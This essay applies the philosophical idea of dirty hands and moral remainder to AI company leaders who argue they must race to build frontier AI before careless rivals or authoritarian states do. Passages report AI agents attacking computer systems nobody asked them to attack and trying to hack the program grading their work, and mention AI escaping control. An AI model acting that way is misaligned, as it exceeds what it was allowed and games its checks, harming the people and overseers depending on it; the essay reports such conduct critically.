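# Dirty hands and moral remainder for leaders who race to keep advanced AI out of worse hands

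## Building a dangerous technology so that others do not build it first

In philosophy, a person has dirty hands when they do a serious wrong that the circumstances justify or require, and remain answerable for it. The political theorist Michael Walzer gave the idea its best-known modern form in 1973, and much of the later writing concerns politicians, such as a minister who lies to the public to prevent a war. The idea may now also apply to the heads of artificial intelligence companies. Several of them say that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe, but that they had better build it because a more careless company or an authoritarian government will otherwise get there first. If they are right, they are doing what the situation calls for, but they are also exposing billions of people to a danger those people never agreed to.

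### The companies and the harms their leaders fear

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Few organisations can build it. In an interview with ChinaTalk, at a time when many Americans were first hearing of the Chinese company DeepSeek, Dario Amodei of Anthropic counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company able to make models at or near the frontier. Four American companies have leaders whose words matter here:

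- **OpenAI** makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, its chief executive, founded it in 2015 with Elon Musk and others as a non-profit. It later took on a for-profit structure, and Musk sued.
- **Google DeepMind** is Google's AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis led it until August 2026, when he became its chairman and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, as Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now heads the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.
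- **Anthropic** makes the Claude models. Amodei, its chief executive, used to work at OpenAI and left, according to Lawfare, because he feared that it did not take the dangers seriously enough.
- **xAI** is the company Musk started in 2023. It merged with his rocket company SpaceX and took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) gives the most systematic list of fears about "powerful AI". Amodei defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He imagines 50 million such minds appearing somewhere in about 2027 and asks what should worry us. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces his five answers in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. The AI might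 have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use it to kill on an enormous scale. A dictator or a rogue company might use it to seize power. It might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands. Rapid change might also destabilise societies in ways that are hard to foresee.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including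 at Anthropic.

The other leaders have spoken in less detail, though some have been blunter. Musk told a jury in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). Altman has compared the threat from superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to pandemics and nuclear war (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). Hassabis was more guarded. In a staff memo quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026), he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, felt "close at hand", and that it was critical to get the next steps right.

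### The argument for building it anyway

The case for going ahead in spite of these fears has four steps.

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not we do.
2. Some of those who would build it are worse than we are: more careless about safety, or likelier to use it to dominate other people.
3. A developer at the front can influence how safely the technology arrives, and a bystander cannot.
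4. So we should build it, and stay at or near the front.

The racing argument is the case for building a dangerous technology so that others do not build it first. Racing means developing frontier AI at a pace set partly by the wish to be ahead of rivals.

The argument needs a strong version of step 1, in which the technology would arrive almost as soon without us, not just eventually. Otherwise, our staying out would give safety research more time. Amodei made this stronger claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that if one company did not build the technology, others would do so "nearly as fast", and called the idea of substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". Eight months later he was asking the whole industry to slow down, and argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He can no longer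 treat the speed of the whole field as fixed, but he can keep part of his January claim, because one company that stops alone may change little while companies and governments acting together change a lot.

Step 4 also assumes, without support from the first three steps, that the influence in step 3 outweighs the effects of adding another competitor at the frontier, which are more money, more talent and more pressure on everyone else to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts roughly this test when he says the idea behind Anthropic was that the total risk from AI would be lower with the company than without it. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and a recruit joins because of it, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies become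 much more interested in the practice. Published safety techniques are supposed to spread in a similar way.

He also denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. This rejects the crudest form of the racing argument but leaves the motive to lead. In the same essay, Amodei says that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, which can pull others along with more force, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". So on his account, the company best placed to do good also does the most to speed up the field.

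### When the feared rival is another company

The earliest clear statement of the argument by one of these leaders is an email Altman sent Musk on May 25, 2015, when Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In the copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". Given that, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit through which the technology would belong to the world. He did not explain in the email why Google would be a bad builder.

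In February 2016, a few months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote to his co-founder Greg Brockman that a win for DeepMind, which Google already owned, would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In court ten years later, he gave a more personal reason. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he traced OpenAI's existence to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. His earlier complaint was about concentrated power, which would be a worry whoever held it, while the later one was about Page's values.

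By 2023 Musk had left OpenAI and regarded it as part of the problem. In April of that year he said he wanted to offer a "third option" beside Google and OpenAI, which he thought too closed and too dependent on Microsoft (The Decoder, 2023). In July he gave fuller reasons for xAI, which Shin recorded. He said that AGI was "inevitable", that spectators do not get to decide the outcome, and that it would be undesirable for one company to monopolise AI. The first two reasons are nearly identical to steps 1 and 3. For step 2 he relied partly on a theory about machine motives. He said a "maximally curious" AI would be the safest kind because it would find a universe with humanity more interesting than one without it. Much of Musk's claim to be the safer builder depends on that theory being right.

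Anthropic makes the same case in more general terms. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company says AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, yet calls building it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

OpenAI began as the alternative to Google, Anthropic's leader left OpenAI because of its attitude to danger, and xAI began as the alternative to both OpenAI and Google. Each founder could apply the racing argument in good faith, but each time they added another company to the race, which the next founder could cite as a reason to enter.

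The leaders' good faith is in dispute. Musk testified in 2026, Axios reported, that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, and he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Altman defended OpenAI's for-profit structure as the only way to raise the money it needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Amodei says there are trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI. People who stand to profit from it have a strong reason to find the racing argument convincing whether or not it is sound.

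### When the feared rival is a state

Altman worried about governments as well as about Google. Shin noted that by 2023 he had voiced the fear that an "autocratic regime" could use advanced AI to harm the world. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* discusses this advertisement alongside an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed AI safety regulation and called Chinese victory the single greatest risk of AI. Someone who ranks the dangers as Andreessen does has little reason to feel guilty about building the technology quickly. The problem of dirty hands is most acute for leaders who think the technology they are building is itself dangerous.

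The clearest example is Amodei, who argued in January 2026 that if every company in the democracies slowed or stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he could see no way to persuade them or to enforce a deal. He proposed denying them advanced chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, which would give the democracies a lead they could "spend" on building more carefully. In September he described a dilemma in which holding back would either deprive humanity of the good AI could do or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building too quickly would be "reckless". In November he again rejected a halt, arguing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

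That September sentence contains two reasons for building AI. One is the benefits that would otherwise be lost, such as cures for diseases. This reason would hold even without rivals, so it is not part of the racing argument, and a leader who relies on it needs to explain why it justifies the present speed.

Mowshowitz read the January essay as affirming a commitment to racing. He supports the chip controls but doubts that an aggressively adversarial approach to China will lead to a good outcome, and he notes that the United States also plans to use AI to gain power over others. He also finds it curious that Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among those who might abuse AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, the democracies and other autocracies. In every case so far, the person making the comparison in step 2 has placed himself on the better side.

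Speeches and essays often combine the worse-company and worse-state versions of the argument, but the two need different evidence. Showing that a worse company would otherwise lead requires evidence about safety records, what rivals do voluntarily, whether they copy good practice, and how soon they would have reached the same point unaided. It also requires explaining why the law cannot deal with the problem, since American companies answer to the same government. Amodei proposes to handle the race between companies in democracies through industry standards and regulation, though he says that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals.

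None of that evidence has much bearing on China. For China, we need to know how many chips the country can get, how close behind its developers are, what its government would do with a lead, and whether it would keep a bargain. Anthropic, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, says both that democracies must lead and that they already have a substantial lead in computing power. A larger lead gives them more room to slow down without losing it.

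At best, the worse-state version shows that some company in a democracy should be ahead, but not which one. If OpenAI and Google would keep the United States in front without Anthropic, then fear of Beijing cannot by itself explain why Anthropic has to be at the frontier, and the same is true of OpenAI and Google. To show that it must lead, a company has to separately defend the claim that its domestic rivals are worse.

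### Justified, excused, and still owing something

Even if a leader can supply all the evidence, something morally wrong might remain, and a small case helps to explain the terms for it. You promise to meet a friend, but on the way you stop to drive an injured stranger to hospital. Breaking the promise is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that a real moral duty counts against it even though weightier reasons make it permissible overall. You have a justification, because the act was right in the circumstances. If you had only an excuse, the act would be wrong but you would be less to blame, as when you miss the meeting because someone gave you the wrong address and you did not check it.

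Even if you were fully justified in breaking an appointment with a friend, you would ring them to explain and perhaps offer to make it up to them. Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for whatever is still owed or fitting after a justified wrong, which can include guilt, regret, apology, explanation or repair. Dirty hands involve a serious wrong, so they may leave a much larger remainder than a broken appointment does.

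An AI executive who says "building this was the best course open to me" is offering a justification, and one who says "my investors would have replaced me" is offering at most an excuse. Neither has yet said anything about a moral remainder. Admitting to mistakes does not settle the matter either, because a mistake is something a person should have done differently, while someone with dirty hands would do the same again and still thinks that they have wronged somebody. Amodei, for example, concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes but holds that its record supports the overall strategy.

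If the racing argument fails, it can at most excuse the leaders who relied on it, not justify what they did. It is harder to say whether they still owe anyone anything if the argument succeeds. They might owe something to the customers who chose to use these systems, to the much larger number of people who bear the risk without having chosen to, or to the citizens of the states whose governments they hoped to beat.

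## What dirty hands are

The name comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, in which a Communist leader called Hoerderer says he has plunged his hands in filth and blood, and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, answered that nobody can. He meant that a leader can do exactly the right thing, judged by its results, and still be guilty of a moral wrong. He explained the idea with two invented cases.

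### The ward boss and the bombs

In the first case, a decent candidate is running in an election that he ought to win. To win, he has to make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who can deliver votes in exchange for school construction contracts over the next four years. The candidate hates the idea, and Walzer suggests several respectable reasons. Some of his supporters back him because they think he would never make such a deal. He may suspect that he cares more about his own candidacy than about the campaign. He may fear that deals like this will later stop him from achieving what he ran for, or he may just think the deal is dishonest. Walzer thinks that if enough depends on the election, the candidate should make the deal anyway, and that we should want a man with these scruples to be the one who makes it.

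The second politician wins office by promising to end a long colonial war, which he has always opposed. He travels to the colonial capital for peace talks and finds a terrorist campaign under way there. He has to decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city. The bombs will go off within 24 hours. He orders the torture, even though he believes that torture is always wrong and often said so during his campaign.

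Walzer thinks that this politician did what he had to do and is now guilty. Feeling sad about it would not be enough. St Augustine described a soldier who grieved over killing in a just war, but he did not think the soldier had done anything wrong. The politician has committed what Walzer calls "a moral crime", and if he were only a politician, he would pretend that his hands were clean.

### How bad the alternative has to be

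In 1973 Walzer didn't say how great a disaster must be to justify torture or the much smaller wrong of corrupt school contracts. He later became much stricter, at least about war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he defined a "supreme emergency" as a threat to a community's survival so grave and close that its leaders may override basic rights. His main example was the Allied bombing of German cities, which deliberately killed thousands of civilians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he thought the early raids, up to roughly the end of 1941, were gravely immoral but justified, because a Nazi victory was likely and would have been so terrible. He condemned as simply immoral the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the later raids on Germany, which were the same sort of act as the early ones but took place after the danger had changed.

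In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", Walzer wrote that dirty hands are not permissible when "anything less than the ongoingness of the community" is at stake. Read literally, this rules out both of his 1973 cases, since neither the election nor the bombs in the apartment buildings would decide whether a whole people survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him as narrowing the whole concept. But *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze 2023) cites an interview in which Walzer agreed that the threshold is lower in peacetime and added that the issue is "of the same sort". The interview is probably the better guide to his view, because he was answering exactly this question.

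Nick and de Wijze say that he sets a higher threshold in war because acts of war kill so many innocent civilians. If that is the reason, an AI leader who puts billions of lives at risk would have to meet the higher threshold even in peacetime.

Walzer is also unclear about what has to be under threat, since he sometimes writes about the lives of a community's members and sometimes about their way of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these are very different losses. People under foreign occupation have often lost important freedoms and still found ways to cope, and it is not obvious that anyone may slaughter innocent people to prevent such a loss. So an AI leader who fears that a careless rival's machines will kill everyone is appealing to a different emergency from a leader who fears domination by an authoritarian state.

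Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, doubts that supreme emergency needs its own rules. He sees it as one important example of a situation that can justify acting against many people's rights, and thinks we already understand the rules for such situations well. On his view, leaders have to dirty their hands in war anyway, and a supreme emergency does not require them to dirty their hands further.

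### Machiavelli, Weber and Williams

The idea is much older than Walzer's 1973 paper. Machiavelli taught that a good man who wants to found or reform a republic must learn "how not to be good". He may have to murder his brother, as Romulus did, or lie to the people, as Numa did. On Walzer's reading, Machiavelli thinks such acts are bad even when they succeed. If success made them good, as readers often take Machiavelli to mean, the founder would only need to learn a more roundabout way of being good. Machiavelli judges whether a ruler used cruelty well by its effects, but he doesn't need to see the effects to know that cruelty is bad. He never says what the successful founder should think of himself afterwards.

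The German sociologist Max Weber contrasted two outlooks in "Politics as a Vocation" (1919). Under an "ethic of ultimate ends", a person does what is right and leaves the results to God. Under an "ethic of responsibility", a person has to answer for the foreseeable results of what they do. Weber thought politics requires the ethic of responsibility, largely because politics works through violence. The contrast is too stark, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because people who think some acts are absolutely forbidden can still care about consequences.

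The racing argument belongs to the ethic of responsibility. A careful developer who can foresee that a careless one will take the lead has to answer for that if they stay out of the race. But a developer who joins the race also has to answer for the foreseeable effects of adding another competitor.

In *Politics and Moral Character*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams wrote mostly about less dramatic acts, which he called "morally disagreeable". His list includes lying, breaking promises, allying with distasteful people, sacrificing the interests of worthy people to those of unworthy ones and, for those in important enough positions, coercion up to blackmail. Williams thought politicians sometimes do these things for a clear and noble purpose, but more often do them just to keep going, or to stop a worthy project from becoming impossible later. An AI company that compromised its principles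 to raise money it needed to stay at the frontier would also be doing it to keep going.

Williams asks whether the victims have a just complaint. If you miss an appointment with a friend because you were driving a stranger to hospital, you owe your friend an explanation, but once they have heard it they have nothing to complain about, so you don't have dirty hands. When a politician has lied to people or used them, they may understand why the politician did it and still be right to say they were wronged.

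Williams thought this sort of moral remainder was especially likely when somebody's rights give way to a calculation about results. Political stakes are often so large, or seem so large, that even a small chance of success appears to justify a great deal. A politician may then override the victims' rights "for the sake of an outside chance". AI leaders talk about human extinction and the end of disease, which are about the largest stakes there could be.

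His list may be too generous, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a politician who has to give an important ministry to a member of a coalition partner instead of a trusted and better-qualified colleague. That is painful for both the politician and the colleague, but nobody has done anything immoral. If every unpleasant compromise counted, everyone in politics or business would have dirty hands and the term would mean very little.

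### A test with four conditions

Nobody above sets out a formal test, but their cases suggest one. A person has dirty hands when:

1. they do a serious wrong;
2. they do it knowingly;
3. they have to do it to avert something much worse; and
4. the justification does not cancel the wrong.

In their survey, Nick and de Wijze report that they disagree about what kind of wrong the first condition needs. Nick thinks dirty hands always involve the violation of a core moral value. De Wijze thinks the dirt comes from immoral circumstances that other people created. His requirement would suit the racing argument, in which the trouble always starts with someone else's recklessness or ambition. But each AI company is also part of the circumstances that its rivals complain about.

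The second condition raises the question of whether the person has to intend the harm. Walzer reserved supreme emergency for leaders who cannot avoid killing innocent people intentionally. Neu disagrees, arguing in *The supreme emergency of war* that leaders already face a supreme emergency if they have moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocent people. The dispute matters for AI because none of the leaders is trying to cause a catastrophe, and most do not foresee one as certain. But they are knowingly building something that they believe might cause one. Musk, for example, told a jury that AI "could kill us all", so he can hardly claim to be unaware of the danger.

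The third condition is the hardest to be sure about. Even in Walzer's torture case, the prisoner only "probably" knows where the bombs are. Walzer accepted that politicians commit crimes they merely think are necessary, and that they are never certain they have found the best way to get the result they want. He took this uncertainty as a reason for them not to override moral rules too quickly or too often.

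Many utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being they produce, would dispute the fourth condition. They regard moral rules as summaries of what has usually worked, so if breaking a rule produces the best result, there is nothing to feel guilty about. Walzer replies that we do not treat rules this way. When we override one for a good reason, we still defend ourselves as though it applied to us, and we rarely feel proud. This is good evidence of how people think, but it does not prove that they are right. Some critics also say that the fourth condition makes the idea of dirty hands contradictory.

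Walzer also denied that a good outcome can cancel the wrong. He was answering the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had suggested that someone who does a terrible thing for a good end is guilty only if that end is never achieved. Walzer wrote that "history has no powers of absolution", and that outcomes have so many causes that a good one may be mostly luck. So a good outcome from advanced AI would not by itself show that the people who raced to build it have clean hands.

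### Cases that look similar

A minister who steals public money fails the third condition, because the theft averts nothing. Williams leaves such people out of his discussion because he thinks a politician's work includes trying to stay in office but not enriching oneself. But he warns that the psychological distance between the two kinds of wrongdoing "may be very small indeed". An AI founder with a large shareholding has the same reason to distrust his own motives as Walzer's candidate did. Profiting from a justified act does not make it corrupt, but if the money was the only good reason for the act, it was not a case of dirty hands.

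Feeling terrible about a decision does not give anyone dirty hands either. Walzer describes a firing squad in which some of the rifles contain blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he is really an executioner. If the execution is legitimate, a soldier who feels guilty is still innocent, and the blanks are a kindness to him. A soldier who believes the prisoner is innocent, but takes part for some overriding political reason, cannot have taken that belief very seriously if the blanks comfort him. An AI executive who loses sleep over the risks could be like either soldier, and we would have to look at what he has done to find out which.

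Philosophers also distinguish dirty hands from strict moral dilemmas. In a strict dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, morality counts equally against both options, and neither choice is justified. Someone with dirty hands has a decisive reason to take one option, but taking it is still wrong.

Excuses are harder to separate, because people often offer an excuse and a justification together. Walzer quotes Hamlet, who says "I must be cruel only to be kind" while being cruel to his mother. "I must be cruel" is an excuse, since Hamlet admits the fault and says he cannot help it. "Only to be kind" is a justification, but not one complete enough for him to deny being cruel. "Our competitors leave us no choice" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the company could not resist the pressure, or that resisting would have left the world worse off. Only the second meaning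 could give an AI executive dirty hands.

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein describes aid agencies in refugee camps as having "spattered hands", because other people's actions have soiled them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that armed factions exploit the food and medicine that the agencies provide, which can prolong the fighting. The agencies must either abandon people who are suffering or stay and contribute to terrible things that they never intended. Rubenstein argues that this is not a case of dirty hands, partly because the agencies do not intentionally do harm to prevent a greater evil.

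If Neu is right that foresight is enough for dirty hands, lack of intention alone cannot separate Rubenstein's spattered hands from dirty ones, because the agencies can foresee what the factions will do. But it still matters that the factions do the fighting. An AI company that publishes a useful safety technique, which a rival then uses to build a more dangerous model, has spattered hands at most. If the company's own model escapes its control, the resulting harm doesn't depend on another group's choice. Speeding up the race is somewhere in between, because rivals choose to hurry but may do so in response to the company's decision to compete.

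### George the chemist

The classic case nearest to the racing argument is that of George, described by Williams in *Against Utilitarianism*, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that he is not keen on it himself, but that George's refusal will not make the job or the laboratory go away. If George declines, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

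A utilitarian will tell George to take the job, and will normally think the answer obvious. Williams objects that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connects that idea with integrity, by which he means roughly that a person's actions should flow from their deepest commitments. The utilitarian asks George to set his commitment aside because of what somebody else would do in his place. Williams was asking whether George has to take the job at all. The problem of dirty hands starts once we have decided that somebody must do the wrong thing, so Williams was not presenting George as an example of it.

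Williams's companion case comes closer to dirty hands. Jim, a visitor to a small South American town, meets a captain who is about to shoot twenty innocent villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to let nineteen of them go if Jim kills one himself. It is easy to think both that Jim should accept and that, if he does, he will have done something dreadful. But the villagers are begging Jim to accept, while most of the people whom AI puts at risk have made no such request.

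George's situation closely matches the first two steps of the racing argument, because the research will go ahead without him and someone worse will do it. Altman reasoned similarly about Google in his 2015 email to Musk. George also needs the salary, so he has a private reason to accept the older chemist's argument, as AI leaders have to accept the racing argument.

However, George would be filling a vacancy, so if he takes the job, his zealous rival cannot have it. Google kept building AI after Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, and OpenAI kept building it after Amodei left. To be in their position, George would have to open a second chemical weapons laboratory and explain how this would make the first one less dangerous. He might argue that the first laboratory would copy his safety rules, but the older chemist gives no such explanation.

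George would also do good by being half-hearted, because the weapons would improve more slowly if he worked more slowly than his rival would have. A leader who accepts the racing argument cannot help this way, because he has to stay at or near the front to have the influence he wants. He has to be roughly as zealous as the people he is worried about, so if he is better than they are, it must be because of how he handles safety or what he does with his lead.

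Even George would need to keep checking whether he was still slowing the work down. Williams remarked that the argument for working from within has "kept many queasy people tied to many appalling ventures" for remarkably long periods.

George would be a junior employee in somebody else's laboratory, whereas the head of an AI company decides what to build, when to release it, and whom to hire. If he tells a hesitant recruit that the technology is coming anyway and that careful people had better build it, he takes the older chemist's role as well as George's. We should have less sympathy for someone who founded the laboratory than for George, who was under pressure.

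The worry about integrity also applies differently, because George would be giving up a cause he believes in, while most AI founders are pursuing theirs. They want the technology to exist if it is safe, and they expect it to do a lot of good. So they are not much like George, whom a moral theory would separate from his own commitments. But Williams's point about special responsibility applies more strongly to them than to George, because they have much more control over what their companies do.

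George probably wouldn't even pass the four-condition test. Helping to develop chemical weapons may well be a serious wrong, and he would be doing it knowingly, but he would avert only somewhat faster research. We would have to raise the stakes, perhaps by supposing that his rival would finish a terrible weapon just in time for a war. AI leaders do claim that the stakes are that high, so they have to show that joining in makes such an outcome less likely.

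George can still walk away without failing in the duties of an office. Walzer thought that most of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things, and that his two politicians had in an important sense chosen to be in such positions. The founders of AI companies had the same right before they started their companies. If one of them now says that competition leaves him no choice, he also has to defend his earlier choice to compete.

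## When necessity would justify racing

An AI leader has dirty hands only if racing is justified. If it isn't, they have simply done something wrong. To justify it, they have to show that they must race in order to avert something much worse. That claim has to meet five requirements, which resemble the ones that just war theory sets for going to war:

1. The threat is grave.
2. It is probable.
3. Nothing less harmful would avert it.
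4. Racing has a real chance of averting it.
5. The harm that racing does is in proportion to the harm that it averts.

A leader has to meet all five conditions. Someone who breaks down a neighbour's door to put out a fire isn't justified if the door was unlocked, or if he then makes the fire worse.

### How grave and how probable the threat is

The threat that could justify racing is the extra danger from letting someone worse build the technology, which is smaller than the total danger of AI. If a careless company's system would have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful company's would have a 15% chance, the careful company can lower the risk by at most ten percentage points by building it first, and the other fifteen remain whichever company wins.

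A ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of catastrophe would still be a grave threat. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a catastrophe as something that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, so the increase is equivalent, on average, to at least ten million deaths.

The threat from an authoritarian state is harder to assess. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, in Current Affairs, objects that autocracy is an internal characteristic of a country, and that we should ask whether the country is aggressive. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. Their suffering matters as much as anyone's, but an American company can't prevent it by building AI first, because the Chinese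 government could still repress its citizens with a system a year behind.

To dominate everyone else, a state would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it take over the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would provide one. The state might need AI fifteen levels of capability ahead of its rivals', whereas people who favour racing tend to assume that at some point a lead of one level is enough. A large lead would be hard to keep, because no AI company can reliably stop a well-resourced state from stealing its models, competitors can train their own systems on a leading model's answers, and a country that feared subjugation might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

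The usual reply is that AI will speed up AI research so much that a small lead quickly becomes an enormous one. This reply has become stronger since 2025. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping build its successors. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this acceleration would also make humans more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case no country would have the advantage.

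For the worst fear about China to come true, its government would have to race to superintelligence, get there first, get far enough ahead, keep control of its systems and use them to dominate other countries. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 33%, which is easily enough to worry about. But the first step may be much less likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If the chance of the first step were 30%, the total would fall to 12%.

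It is easier to show that a rival company will build the technology, since several are already building it. The hard part is showing that the rival is much more dangerous than the company making the argument.

### Whether anything less harmful would work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their main case against racing with a series of payoff tables for two countries. They start with the view they reject and revise the numbers as they argue. Only the order of the numbers matters, and these are the payoffs to one of the two countries:

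| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race even though both would prefer that neither did. In the bottom row, a country does best by holding back if its rival holds back too. This is a stag hunt, in which the problem is whether the two countries can trust each other.

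The argument is about national self-interest, but its authors say the same points also undermine the moral case for racing. They take no stand on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think this scenario is unrealistic, because a country that races persuades its rival to race as well.

However, the racing argument assumes that others will build AI regardless. A leader who believes this can accept the whole bottom row and still race, because 1 is better than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give their best answer in a footnote: human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, a race that greatly raised the risk of extinction could be worse than losing, and the 1 should perhaps be below the 0.

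They also list alternatives to racing. Countries could agree on safety rules, check that everyone follows them and punish those who don't. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated substantially during the Cold War. Countries could also threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, though that might lead to nuclear war.

Some alternatives to racing don't need China's consent. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If that is right, better chip controls would do more to keep China behind than speeding up Anthropic would. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, slowing American companies would slow China too, partly because the American models that Chinese developers draw on would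 be less capable.

A chief executive can fairly answer that companies don't control exports or sign treaties. If governments won't act, the alternative doesn't exist yet, and a company may have to choose between racing and leaving the field. But the chief executive can only give this answer if the company is pressing governments to act. The Institute for Progress reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies did so in July 2026, when they called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

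Companies can also act without waiting for a government. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that they do safety research together. They can also compete without trying to be first, so a leader who says racing is necessary has to explain why second place isn't good enough.

### Whether racing makes the outcome safer

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, argues that developers with better intentions should "not hold back too much", because well-resourced actors whose goals fit poorly with humanity's wellbeing are already pursuing AGI more or less unhindered. In his view, the better-intentioned developers should at least provide a counterbalance. He compares this to the reasoning of the American scientists who worked on the atomic bomb because they knew Nazi Germany was pursuing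 one, although he doesn't think AGI is comparable to a bomb.

A counterbalance helps if good and bad systems will coexist and the good ones can restrain the bad. It helps much less if the danger is that somebody's first sufficiently powerful system escapes control, because adding a developer adds another system that might escape.

Amodei's Race to the Top is a more detailed account of how a careful company could make others safer. In it, rivals copy Anthropic's safety techniques and match the practices that attract recruits. Amodei also expects the public to oversee the industry better when a company publishes detailed analyses of the risks, and says customers and journalists sometimes add to the pressure. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it, and thinks people underestimate it for the same reason.

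This mechanism is plausible and could help even if Anthropic never won anything. But his main evidence, his own experience of recruiting, shows that competitors became more interested in a practice, not that they became safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

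Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while also racing to the top, which induces others to do both. He thinks this is a bad bargain because he considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can pull others upward without being in the lead. Amodei answers that the leader can pull harder, so they disagree about whether the extra influence is worth the extra speed.

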